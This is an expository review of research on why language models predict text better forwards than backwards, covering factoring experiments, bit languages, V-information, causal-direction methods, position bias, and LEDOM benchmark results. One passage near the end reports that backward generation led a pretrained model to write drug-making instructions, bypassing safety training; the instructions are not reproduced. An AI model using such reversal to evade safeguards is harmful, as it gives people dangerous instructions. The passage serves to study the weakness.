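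The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible and learned to multiply them, though imperfectly. The backward model did much worse. The product completely determines q, but the backward model's loss on q was still 8.41 nats. A perfect predictor that couldn't see the product would have a loss of 8.98 nats on q, so the model extracted only 0.57 nats of information about q from the product, or about 6% of what was available.

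The model could gain even those 0.57 nats without factoring, because a large product makes a large q more likely, and the size of the product alone gives about 0.58 nats of information about q. The loss on the product fits the same explanation. A predictor using only the distribution of product sizes and the fact that the products end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would have a loss of about 21.6 nats. The backward model therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about which primes make up a product, though it found p by division almost perfectly once it had seen q.

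Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size probably can't even represent the backward probabilities, because it would then contain an efficient method of factoring. Much of cryptography relies on no such method existing. In their talk, they call the task "likely not computable by a neural network".

This argument applies to long numbers, but the numbers here are short. An ordinary computer can factor any product in the dataset almost instantly by trying every prime below 100,000. A model could also memorise the answers, since a random sample of 100 million lines should include nearly 90% of the 46 million pairs. The backward model didn't learn to factor in this experiment, but it might still have been able to represent the solution.

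The gap in the example grows with the context window, as it does in real text. With a very short window, the forward model would no longer have p in its context when it reached the product, and it would lose much of its advantage.

The effect is much smaller on ordinary text, however, where the backward loss is at most about 3% higher than the forward loss, compared with 35% on the primes. Larger backward models also usually predict text better than smaller forward ones. If text contains problems as hard to reverse as multiplication, they account for only a small part of the loss.

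### Languages made of bits

Factoring is an unusually hard problem, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also studied much simpler languages. Each line contains a random string of bits, x, followed by a second string, y, of the same length. Each bit of y is the sum of certain bits of x, where 1 + 1 = 0. A square matrix of zeros and ones specifies which bits of x go into each bit of y. The languages use only invertible matrices, so y also determines x.

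If the matrix is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, each bit of y depends on only a few bits of x, which should make the language easier to learn forwards. But the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually less sparse, so the same language should be harder to learn backwards.

For example, let the first bit of y equal the first bit of x, and let every later bit of y be the sum of two neighbouring bits of x:

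y₁ = x₁ and yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁

If x is 1011, then y is 1110. Solving these equations for x gives

xᵢ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ

With 25 bits, the forward matrix has 49 nonzero entries out of 625, and its inverse has 325. The last bit of x is the sum of all 25 bits of y. Such sums are hard to learn because any 24 of the bits give no information about the total, so a model that has learned most of the rule still predicts no better than chance.

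The count of 325 overstates the difficulty for a backward model, though, because only the first of its 25 predictions is hard. The model predicts x₂₅ first, and for that it needs all 25 bits of y. It is then given the true x₂₅ before it predicts x₂₄, which is y₂₅ + x₂₅. Every remaining bit is also the sum of two bits already in its context.

Papadopoulos and colleagues confirmed numerically that inverses tend to be denser. They generated random 30-by-30 matrices with between 30 and 250 nonzero entries. On average the inverses had more nonzero entries than the originals, levelling off at about 450, or half of the 900 entries.

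They then trained a 162-million-parameter model on 25-bit languages whose matrices had between 25 and 75 nonzero entries. The final loss was generally higher for denser matrices. The trend was unclear among the sparsest, because a model either learned the whole matrix quickly or got stuck on the last few entries. Of two models trained at the same density, one came close to the optimum and the other failed on a single bit. These are failures of learning, since a large enough network could represent any of these languages.

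Another experiment tested how well models adapt to a small change in a language they already know. Forward and backward models first learned a 20-bit language whose forward matrix had 26 nonzero entries and whose inverse had 30. The backward model took much longer to learn it, again because of a single bit. The researchers then flipped a few entries of the forward matrix and trained both models for another 400 steps.

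| Entries flipped | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 0.353 ± 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.354 ± 0.007 | 0.371 ± 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.367 ± 0.014 | 0.387 ± 0.013 |

The forward model adapted better on average in all three cases, and its advantage grew with the number of flips. But the error ranges overlap in each case, so the evidence is modest.

Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a stronger effect in languages that use logic gates such as AND instead of sums. Computer scientists believe that some circuits of such gates are easy to run but infeasible to invert. If so, a backward model might be unable to represent what a forward model learns.

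### Why would the forward direction be the easy one?

Sparsity alone doesn't favour either direction. If someone builds a language from a sparse backward matrix, the forward model will usually have the harder task. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore need a reason why human languages would be sparse forwards, and they suggest communication.

Their argument involves three speakers who share a language. Alice and Bob are humans who predict what comes next, while Carol is an alien who predicts what came before. Alice wants to teach Bob a modified version of the language through examples. This works only if the modification is simple for someone who predicts forwards, and Alice must also be able to learn it herself. A change that is sparse forwards is usually less sparse backwards, so Carol will find it harder to learn than Bob does.

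Languages will accumulate patterns that are easy to learn forwards if they change mainly in ways that people can teach each other. If a pattern happened to be easier to learn backwards, speakers would have a reason to reverse its order. After enough changes, forward models would have an advantage in every human language.

Some evidence supports the premise that languages adapt to the people who process them. *Human languages order information efficiently* (2015) found that natural languages have word orders that are easier to process than expected by chance. The argument also needs these orders to be harder for a backward predictor, which this finding doesn't establish. *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024) simulates how common word orders could arise, but it assumes that they should be easy to learn through next-word prediction, so it isn't independent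 evidence for that assumption.

The argument also assumes that changes to a language behave like small changes to a matrix. Real changes include new words, altered pronunciations and shifts in word order, and it isn't obvious that most of them are harder to learn in reverse. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this part of their account only on strings of bits. A more direct test would measure whether backward models adapt more slowly than forward models to documented changes in real languages.

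Another difficulty is that the gap in real text keeps growing as the context window lengthens, up to several hundred tokens. Alice teaches Bob the rules of a language, and many of those apply within a sentence. To explain the longer connections, the argument would have to cover how people arrange whole documents. It might, because writers also want readers to follow them from beginning to end, and they usually introduce a person or a term before relying on it.

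The argument also doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger in French than in English. Speakers of both languages learn and predict forwards, so both languages should be under the same pressure. An explanation would need to identify a measurable feature of French that makes it simpler forwards or more complicated backwards.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

Ordinary information theory can't describe these differences, because it assumes a perfect predictor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for predictors with limited abilities. They start with a set of allowed models, V, which might contain all networks of a certain design. The uncertainty about Y given X is then the lowest average loss that any model in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. The usable information, or V-information,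 is the amount by which seeing X lowers that loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible model, this equals Shannon's mutual information, which is the same from X to Y as from Y to X. If V is restricted, the two directions can differ. Computation can also create usable information. For someone with the public key and unlimited computing power, an encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about its subject as the original. But a model that can only process ordinary language gets almost no information from the message until someone decrypts it.

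Xu and colleagues demonstrated the difference on short videos of digits moving according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so Shannon's measure can't reveal their order. Using V-information, they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart, because nearby frames are easier for a network to predict from each other.

V-information describes a directional gap precisely but doesn't explain why ordinary text would have one. It is also defined using the best model in V, whether or not training would find that model. It therefore reflects limits on what models can represent, but includes failures of learning only if V is restricted to models that training can reach.

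Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a gap must exist for certain data. Their proof uses one-way permutations, which rearrange the n-bit strings in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. If X is a random string and Y is its image under such a permutation, the best predictor that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a feasible amount of time) has a higher total loss when it predicts Y and then X than when it predicts X and then Y. The difference grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n. The theorem assumes that one-way permutations exist, as much of cryptography does.

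They also tested the idea on rule 30, a simple system made of a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A transformer that saw the starting row and predicted the row eight steps later reached the lowest possible loss. When it had to predict the rows in the opposite order, its loss stayed above that minimum.

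The chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues is closer to ordinary data. They recorded games either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. The moves determine the position, so both formats contain the same information, but models had a higher loss when the position came first. The difference vanished when the models were trained with little compute, much as the gap in text is small for small models. However, the moves stayed in their usual order in both formats, so the experiment reversed the order of the two parts, not the order of the tokens.

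The difference in memory between directions is another possible source of the gap, and it appears even in very simple processes. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) gives an example that uses only coin tosses. The process outputs a random bit. If the bit is 1, it outputs another 1. If the bit is 0, it outputs a second random bit and then a 1. It repeats these steps forever.

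With fair coins, the output has an average uncertainty of 0.6 bits per symbol in both directions. But the smallest machine that predicts it optimally must store 1.52 bits on average when reading forwards and 1.85 when reading backwards.

This difference in memory need not produce a large gap in loss. *Taxonomy of Prediction* describes processes that look almost random but contain very long-range correlations. An optimal predictor must store information about these correlations, although they improve its predictions only slightly. Similarly, a backward model of text could miss many distant connections and still have a loss only 1% or 2% higher than a forward model's.

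### Cause and effect

Researchers who study causation use a related asymmetry to tell causes from effects. Suppose Y is a function of X plus random noise independent of X. The errors in predicting Y from X then don't depend on X, but the errors in predicting X from Y usually depend on Y, which makes the relationship more complicated to describe in that direction.

*Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this principle, which holds that data take fewer bits to describe if the description gives the cause before the effect. This is compatible with the chain rule because the count includes the bits needed to describe the model itself. Two perfect models can have the same loss even if one is much more complicated, and the more complicated one may be harder to learn.

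Learning speed might then reveal the causal direction. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) trained small networks to predict Y from X and X from Y, and took the direction learned faster to be the causal one. This method was right in 26 of 30 tests on synthetic data when the two variables were first put on the same scale, but in only 6 of 30 when they weren't.

This test compares the loss on Y given X with the loss on X given Y, and leaves out the loss on whichever variable comes first. Even perfect predictors can have different losses in the two directions under this comparison, as they do on the individual digits of the multiplication table. The test therefore doesn't measure an arrow of time in the sense used for language models.

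It is also unclear which parts of a text are causes. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb for language data, that whatever someone produces first typically causes what they produce later. The rule applies only if the later part responds to the earlier one, not if both have a common cause. An answer clearly responds to a question, but a novelist may plan the ending before writing the first chapter, and a news report often gives the outcome before the events that led to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave open whether one theory could cover causation, V-information and the arrow of time.

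### Chaotic motion in reverse

*An Arrow of Time in Stable Autonomous Generation* (Lu, October 2026) proves that some processes cannot be generated stably in reverse, however large the model is. The proof covers systems that produce a continuous motion without outside input. Such a system is stable if its internal state returns towards the intended motion after a small disturbance.

A system that moves around a simple loop can be stable both forwards and backwards in time, but the Lorenz attractor, a well-known example of chaos, is not. Its equations draw nearby states towards a butterfly-shaped set, on which the motion never settles into a repeating cycle. Running the equations backwards traces the same paths in reverse but pushes nearby states away from the set.

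Lu proved that adding a correction or extra hidden variables to pull the state back towards the attractor can't fix this if the reversed motion has to be exact. The attractor consists of infinitely many thin layers, and the correction must be zero on all of them to leave the motion unchanged. This suggests why it can't pull in states that lie between the layers, although the full proof relies on a more general argument about entropy. The result covers all sufficiently smooth systems that have a finite number of variables and whose output depends continuously on their internal state.

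Lu illustrated the theorem with two networks of 500 units, one trained on a Lorenz signal and the other on the same signal reversed. Both followed their signals closely while they received the true values as input. When they received their own output instead, the forward network kept producing the butterfly shape, while the reversed one developed a large oscillation.

The theorem has little direct bearing on the gap in text. It concerns exact and stable generation of a continuous, deterministic motion, whereas a language model samples from a finite set of tokens and never has to reproduce one prescribed path. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token given the true context, and both of Lu's networks did well in the corresponding condition. The result could be more relevant to whether backward models drift when they write long passages, but Lu doesn't study text, and the theorem would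 have to be extended to cover it.

### Is an arrow of time a sign of intelligence?

EPFL's news article *Large Language Models feel the direction of time* (2024) links the arrow of time to "intelligent agents processing information" and suggests that it could help detect intelligence or life. In their paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues pose this only as a question for future research.

The idea that an arrow of time could help identify intelligence is speculation, and the artificial datasets show that a gap between the two directions is not enough to do so. Lists of primes and their products have a much larger arrow of time than any human language tested, and rule 30, which is only a row of cells following a fixed rule, also has one. Knowing which direction is easier to predict isn't enough either, because printing the same products before their factors would reverse the arrow.

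A useful test would have to distinguish the gap in messages from the gap in natural processes that are merely hard to reverse. This would require measuring the gap in many kinds of data with known origins, some produced by living things and some not.

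## Does the gap come from language or from the transformer?

The gap requires both an asymmetry in the text and an imperfect predictor, so neither language nor the transformer could produce it alone. It is still unclear how much the kind of network affects the gap's size.

The forward advantage also appears in GRUs and LSTMs, and its size varies between languages, which suggests that it comes from language. With the same 405-million-parameter transformer, Papadopoulos and colleagues found gaps of 0.94% in Turkish, 1.46% in German and 2.18% in Indonesian. But the transformer may contribute too. Its attention mechanism, which lets each position draw on the other tokens it can see, tends to favour certain positions regardless of which tokens are there. A gap also appears when transformers learn random strings, which have no grammar or meaning.

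### Why neither is enough alone

If a language's text had exactly the same statistics in both directions, forward and backward models with the same architecture would be trained on statistically identical data. Any quirk of the network would affect both equally, so their expected losses would be the same. A gap between matched models therefore requires asymmetric data.

Papadopoulos and colleagues make a similar point, but they specify that the asymmetry must lie in how easily the models in question can learn the data. Different kinds of network could have difficulty with different asymmetries.

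In *OrderGPT*, Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026) prove that a limited network need not have a gap between forward and backward prediction, even when the limit makes a scrambled order harder to predict. They restrict the number of features the network can use to choose its output, and consider sequences in which each token depends only on its neighbour and the statistics are the same in both directions. Two features are enough to predict some of these sequences perfectly, forwards or backwards, but an order that jumps from the first token to the third can need almost as many features as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

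Scrambling also slows learning in practice. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that left-to-right training converges much faster than training on a fixed random order. Orders that scramble tokens only within short blocks converge at speeds in between.

On real text, the network affects the size of the gap. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a transformer with 22 million parameters and a GRU with 56 million on French, and the two reached almost the same forward loss. The transformer's backward loss was 1.49% higher than its forward loss, while the GRU's was 0.30% higher. In English, the same two designs had gaps of 0.11% for the transformer and 0.22% for the GRU, so the transformer doesn't always have the larger gap.

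The language has a more consistent effect. The gap was larger in French than in English in all six recurrent networks and in transformers of six sizes. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs, but this consistency is hard to explain if the gap comes mainly from something specific to attention.

### The reversal-invariance theorem

Sahasrabudhe predicts no gap, so forward and backward training should have indistinguishable learning curves. The prediction is based on a theorem called reversal invariance, under which, for any setting of a model's parameters, another setting gives exactly the same loss on the reversed text.

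Sahasrabudhe's proof has three steps. The first is to rename the tokens, in case a tokenizer built from reversed text uses different ones, and rearrange the model's parameters to match. The second is to flip the position labels, so the last position takes the label of the first. The third is to run the network on the reversed text with a reversed causal mask.

Reversing the mask restores the original task. For example, reversing the text QU gives UQ. With a reversed mask, the network reads UQ from right to left, so it predicts Q first and then U given Q, just as a forward model does on QU. An ordinary backward model keeps the usual mask and reads UQ from left to right, so it predicts U first and then Q given U, which are different probabilities. The theorem shows only that the order in which a text is stored doesn't matter, as long as the model still reads from the text's original beginning.

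To support the prediction, the theorem would have to hold with the usual mask, so that every forward model has a backward model of the same size that gives each text the same probability. The chain rule fixes what the backward probabilities should be, but calculating them directly from a forward model means adding up the probabilities of every possible beginning. For a beginning of only ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the sum has about 10⁴⁷ terms. Some texts allow a shortcut, but others, such as lists of large primes and their products, probably don't. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of the same size can find a shortcut, or that training would find it as quickly.

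Experiments contradict the prediction. In the runs by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the forward and backward curves separated early and stayed apart.

Sahasrabudhe allows for small deviations caused by tokenizers, special tokens and limited data. Tokenizers and special tokens can't explain these results, because both models used the same tokens and had a start marker. Limited data is also unlikely to explain them, since the gap persisted over billions of tokens. Sahasrabudhe ran no experiments and relies on the matching curves of Yu and colleagues, but their chart is too coarse to show a gap of the usual size.

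### Random strings

A benchmark of random strings tests the transformer without any language. Each string has eight characters, chosen from 26 letters and ten digits. The data consist of 40,000 input-target pairs, and each target is paired with K different inputs.

With K = 5, there are 8,000 targets. An input determines its target, so the lowest possible loss from input to target is zero. In the other direction, a perfect model gives each of the five matching inputs a probability of 1/5, so its loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The benchmark subtracts this minimum from the measured loss to get the excess loss.

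GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, was trained from scratch. At K = 5, its excess loss was 1.16 nats higher when predicting inputs from targets than when predicting targets from inputs. The gap was only 0.22 nats for a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention or a causal mask. At K = 1, neither network had a gap.

These figures suggest that the gap comes from the transformer, since the strings are random and subtracting the floor removes the known difference in uncertainty. But the two directions still differ in how much a model has to memorise, as a rough estimate shows.

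A random string of eight characters contains 8 · ln 36 ≈ 28.7 nats of information. To go from input to target at K = 5, a model can store the 8,000 target strings, which takes 0.23 million nats. It must also store which target goes with each of the 40,000 inputs. Each choice takes ln 8,000 ≈ 9.0 nats, which adds 0.36 million nats. To go from target to input, it has to store all 40,000 input strings.

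| Inputs per target | To memorise, input to target (nats) | To memorise, target to input (nats) | GPT-2 gap (nats) | Perceptron gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | none | none |
| K = 5 | 0.6 million | 1.1 million | 1.16 | 0.22 |

The first two columns are estimates, not benchmark results. Storing the pairs more compactly would change them slightly, but the model would still have to memorise about twice as much for the backward task at K = 5. The model also gets more practice on the forward task, because each target string is the answer five times per pass through the data and each input string only once.

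At K = 1 the two directions are the same kind of task, so by symmetry no network can show a systematic gap between them. The benchmark is therefore consistent with the view that asymmetric data are necessary for a gap, even though its data contain no language.

The perceptron's smaller gap suggests that the network matters. But the perceptron also had much lower excess loss in both directions, and a network that has nearly finished memorising both tasks can show only a small gap between them. Training lasted 20 passes with no held-out pairs, so the results mostly reflect how fast each network memorises. A fairer test would give GPT-2 about 20,000 pairs in the backward task and 40,000 in the forward one, so that it had roughly the same amount to memorise in each.

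The exact size of the GPT-2 gap is also uncertain. The floor of ln 5 applies to a whole string, but the software used to train GPT-2 normally averages the loss over tokens. If the benchmark used that average, it subtracted too much in the backward direction.

In both of the benchmark's tasks, GPT-2 read a string and wrote its partner from left to right. The tasks reversed the mapping between strings but not the order of tokens, so neither trained a backward model. The loss covered only the answer. The experiment is evidence about how transformers learn to invert a mapping, which may contribute to the arrow of time in text, but it doesn't measure that arrow.

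### Is the left context more informative?

In the LEDOM paper, Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of language. They argue that discourse, causality and syntax make the left context more informative about a token than the right context. Tokens would then be less predictable on average for a backward model, and a backward model of limited size would make larger errors.

The claim about averages contradicts the chain rule, because the uncertainties add up to the entropy of the passage in either direction. In running text, the averages are also equal in both directions for any fixed length of context, as in Shannon's calculation for letters.

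Greater uncertainty doesn't imply greater error either. A fair coin toss is as uncertain as a two-outcome event can be, but a model that always gives each side a probability of 1/2 predicts it as well as possible. Larger errors come from patterns that a model can't represent or hasn't learned.

The explanation could be right in a weaker form, if the left context is easier to use. In the coin-toss process studied by Crutchfield and colleagues, the past and the future share 1.25 bits of information, so each is equally informative about the other. But an optimal forward predictor has to store about 0.3 bits more than this, and an optimal backward predictor 0.6 bits more. Yin and colleagues do not give a similar measurement for text.

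### Attention and position

At each position, attention gives the visible tokens weights that add up to 1. Luo and colleagues suspected that a preference for certain positions might explain why token order affects perplexity, so they examined the weights in their forward, backward and scrambled models. They averaged the weights over 64 passages for each context length.

Before training, attention weights were almost even across tokens. After training, the forward and backward models both gave more weight to the nearest and most distant tokens than to those in between. The scrambled models spread their attention much more evenly in the early and middle layers, and in most layers they gave less weight to tokens that were further away. Luo and colleagues also found that published models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, give more weight to near and very distant tokens.

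This could help explain why scrambled models do so badly, but it is weak evidence about the gap between forward and backward models, because their attention patterns were similar and differed most in the early layers. Causation could also run the other way, because scrambling moves related words apart and a model may spread its attention to find them. Luo and colleagues didn't alter the attention pattern to see whether the loss would change.

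Part of the preference comes from the architecture. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the causal mask favours the earliest tokens, because every later position can attend to them and their influence builds up from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds the effects of positional encodings and of residual connections, which carry a position's own information to the next layer. Together, these effects often produce a U-shaped pattern, with more influence at both ends of the context than in the middle.

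Training data also matter. In the 2025 experiments, models with a causal mask but no positional encoding could learn a bias towards the beginning of the sequence from their training data, but no other positional bias. Luo and colleagues attribute the attention patterns to both the architecture and the data.

All these preferences depend on the model's reading order. The earliest token read is the first in the passage for a forward model and the last for a backward model. The same preference could help the forward model more if the opening of a passage were more useful than its end. This is plausible for whole documents, but much less so for slices that begin and end at arbitrary points.

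A trained model can also keep attending to the same positions when the text is reversed. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compared normal and reversed input to Llama-2-7B and found that the last token's attention had nearly the same distribution over positions in both cases, although the words at those positions were different.

The evidence for an architectural cause is stronger in Mamba, a type of network that keeps a running summary of its input instead of using attention. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) reports that small Mamba models have trouble matching a sequence with its reverse. The researchers suspected a component that combines neighbouring tokens asymmetrically, and adding a connection that bypassed it largely removed the problem. None of the attention studies described here ran an equivalent test on the forward–backward gap in text.

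### Looking for direction in the text itself

Yang and colleagues' OrderGPT experiment comes close to removing reading order from the network. They gave each position in a 1,024-token window a random label and first trained a transformer to predict the tokens in random orders. They then measured how much the model attended to each position when predicting another, and placed strongly linked positions close together.

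This recovers the sequence but not which end comes first. To decide, they chose the direction in which attention from later tokens to earlier ones was stronger than attention from earlier tokens to later ones. The recovered order almost matched normal reading order, with a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical and −1 means exactly reversed.

Neither the labels nor the random orders contained any clue to the direction, so a real asymmetry in attention would have to come from the text. However, a random choice between the two ends would be right half the time, and Yang and colleagues describe only two such experiments on text. They also didn't train a model on the reverse of the learned order, so they can't say which of the two orders gives a lower loss.

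The forward direction may have no advantage within single sentences. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on European Parliament speeches in ten languages. The speeches had their punctuation removed and whole words reordered within each sentence, from slight shuffling to complete reversal. Versions close to the reversed order had slightly lower losses than the corresponding versions close to normal order. The difference was about 6% of the effect of complete shuffling, but it was consistent enough across languages to be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0098).

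The figure combines complete reversal with partly shuffled versions, so it doesn't measure the usual gap. Still, it shows that a transformer with an ordinary causal mask doesn't always learn the more natural order better. It also fits the finding that the forward advantage grows with context, since connections between sentences may favour forward prediction even if word order within sentences doesn't.

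A preference for forward text can also come from earlier training. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), reversed text was harder to learn than normal text for transformers first trained on artificial data with a language-like structure. A pretrained model's preference for forward text is therefore poor evidence about its architecture.

### Experiments that could separate the two

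The most direct way to test whether the gap comes from language would be to change the text and keep the network the same. Researchers could shuffle the order of sentences in each document and train new forward and backward models on the shuffled text. Sentence order would then be statistically the same in both directions, so any remaining gap would have to come from within sentences. Shuffling whole paragraphs instead would show at what distance the asymmetry arises.

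To test whether the gap comes from the transformer, researchers could keep the text the same and change the attention, for example by weakening the preference for the most distant tokens equally in the forward and backward models. Both losses would probably rise, but the forward loss should rise more if that preference causes the gap.

Another useful test would be to train several kinds of network on all eleven languages and compare them at equal forward loss. If the text mainly determines the gap, the order of the languages by gap size should be roughly the same for each kind of network. So far, the gap is larger in French than in English for both recurrent networks and transformers, but two languages are too few to establish a ranking.

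## What does a backward model do well and badly?

A backward model can write a plausible lead-up to a given ending, but it is much worse than a forward model at answering questions, solving math problems and writing code. When it only has to choose between options, it sometimes does better than a forward model, depending on the test and on how researchers turn its probabilities into a choice.

### LEDOM and its forward twin

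Yin and colleagues compared LEDOM with forward models of the same size on nine standard tests. In four of them, the model writes its own answer: trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions people typed into Google (NQ-Open), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). The other five are multiple choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

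| Test | Random guessing | Forward, 2 | Backward, 2 | Forward, 7 | Backward, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | about 0 | 40.2 | 19.8 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| NQ-Open | about 0 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 19.3 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval | about 0 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 55.2 | 53.3 | 58.3 | 53.0 |
| MMLU | 25 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
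| OpenBookQA | 25 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 37.8 |

On TriviaQA, the larger backward model did about as well as the smaller forward one. It was far weaker at mathematics and programming, where its extra size didn't help. It solved 2 of the 164 HumanEval problems, while its forward counterpart solved 22.

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a short passage, so random guessing would score about 50%. LEDOM scored 37.77%, probably because it chose "no" almost every time. "Yes" is the right answer to 62.17% of the development questions (Clark, Lee and colleagues, *BoolQ*, 2019), so always choosing "no" would score 37.83%.

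LEDOM clearly beats random guessing on only one multiple-choice test, HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Yin and colleagues count the smaller LEDOM's wins on BoolQ and OpenBookQA as signs of semantic understanding, but always answering "yes" on BoolQ would beat its 61.4%, and all four models score close to random guessing on OpenBookQA.

### Why a small gap in loss can mean a large gap in scores

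Loss is normally a good guide to test scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted test results against loss and found that models of different sizes and training methods fell on a single curve. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that a difference of 0.05 in loss went with a difference of only 1 or 2 percentage points in average accuracy, though its models had 150 million parameters.

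A backward model can predict text better than a forward model and still score lower on a test. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter backward model that scored 11 points lower on HellaSwag than their 2-billion-parameter forward model, even though the backward model had the lower loss. It also scored 22 points lower than its forward counterpart, whose loss was only 0.051 nats lower.

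This is possible because loss is an average over all the tokens in ordinary text, whereas a test depends on one kind of prediction. Questions usually come before their answers, so a forward model gets practice at predicting answers from questions, and a backward model at predicting questions from answers. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(answer | question) = P(question | answer) · P(answer) / P(question)

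When a question has four options, a backward model can use this formula by scoring each option in turn. When it has to write its own answer, there are far too many possible answers to score.

Yin and colleagues instead had LEDOM write the answer directly. They gave it each question with the tokens reversed, and it then generated the working and the answer. In normal reading order, the result starts with the answer, followed by the working and then the question. Few real documents look like this, so LEDOM had little relevant training data. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that tests designed for forward models may understate what LEDOM can do.

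The format also makes the model state its conclusion before working it out. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day. LEDOM wrote the last sentence of its solution first, saying that Janet makes $16. It then filled in earlier steps that lead to 16, with eight eggs sold and a price of "3-1=$2".

Programs cause a similar problem. Each line relies on definitions above it, so a backward model has to use a variable before writing its definition. For factual questions, the low trivia scores are more likely due to the unfamiliar format than to word order. Yin and colleagues suggest that recall is harder for a backward model because names usually come before descriptions, as in "Paris is the capital of France". But that order should help with a question about France's capital, because a backward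 model learns to predict "Paris" from "is the capital of France".

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that loss and accuracy can be only loosely related. They trained 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on multiplications of numbers with up to four digits, then had the models pick the correct equation from four options. Each wrong option differed from the correct equation by one digit.

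| Format | Forward loss | Backward loss | Forward accuracy | Backward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m × n = p | 0.86 | 0.94 | 99.8% | 59.7% |
| p = m × n | 0.94 | 0.86 | 97.8% | 100% |

In both formats, the model with the harder direction had a loss 0.08 higher, but the gap in accuracy was 40 points in one format and 2 points in the other.

### Writing what came before

Backward models do best at writing the text that comes before a given passage. Yin and colleagues gave LEDOM the sentence "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business." It wrote a backstory in which Mike is the first in the family to graduate from college, saves up for the fees through part-time work, and takes a good job at a bank but doesn't want to do it for life. The remark about the job comes last in the story, so the model wrote it first and the earlier events afterward.

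LEDOM can also write a question for a given answer. Given a short calculation showing that three eggs a day make 21 a week, it wrote a problem about a cat that loves eggs, ending "If she eats 3 eggs a day, how many in a week?" Given the line "Now I become death, the destroyer of worlds", it wrote a passage about Robert Oppenheimer at the first atomic bomb test.

Other samples are less successful. Given the ending of a fairy tale about Princess Elara, LEDOM wrote a scene about a Princess Lara. Given a list of the primes up to 20 as a program's output, it wrote code that looks for primes, but the instruction above the code is to find the prime factors of a number.

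In another sample, LEDOM was given an ending that congratulated readers on having learned how to make drugs, and it wrote detailed instructions to come before it. Yin and colleagues conclude that existing safety mechanisms don't carry over to backward generation. The sample is weak evidence for this, because LEDOM had only been pretrained, and they don't report what the matching forward model would write in a comparable case.

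All these samples were selected. Yin and colleagues don't say how many attempts failed, and they didn't have people rate the backstories or questions against a forward model's. The samples show that LEDOM can write a sensible lead-up, but not how often it does, or whether a forward model with suitable instructions would do better.

### Choosing between two versions of an abstract

Choosing an answer can be much easier than producing one, even for forward models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 such models on questions that ask for a fact in the reverse direction. GPT-5 recalled 74% of these facts, compared with 82.9% for direct questions. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

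A backward model has no clear disadvantage when it only has to choose between two complete texts. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) tested this with BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

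Researchers trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on neuroscience papers, in both directions, and tested how often they picked the true abstract. The backward models did so slightly more often than the forward models, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). The smallest models roughly matched the human experts who had taken the test, and the largest models of both kinds did better than the experts.

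The backward models' separate tokenizer matters less here than in a comparison of losses, because each model is scored only on how its own perplexities differ between two versions of the same abstract. The tokenizer may still have helped, since slightly more of its vocabulary was neuroscience terms (27% against 25.4%).

When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with a shared tokenizer and start markers, they again found no significant difference (p = 0.19). They also did not reproduce the 2024 finding that backward models agreed less than forward ones with human experts about which abstracts were difficult. With only 200 test cases, though, neither study could reliably detect a difference of a few points.

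BrainBench suits forward and backward models equally well because it depends on the probability of a whole abstract, which by the chain rule is the same in either direction. The model never has to go from a question to an answer.

### Scoring the question instead of the answer

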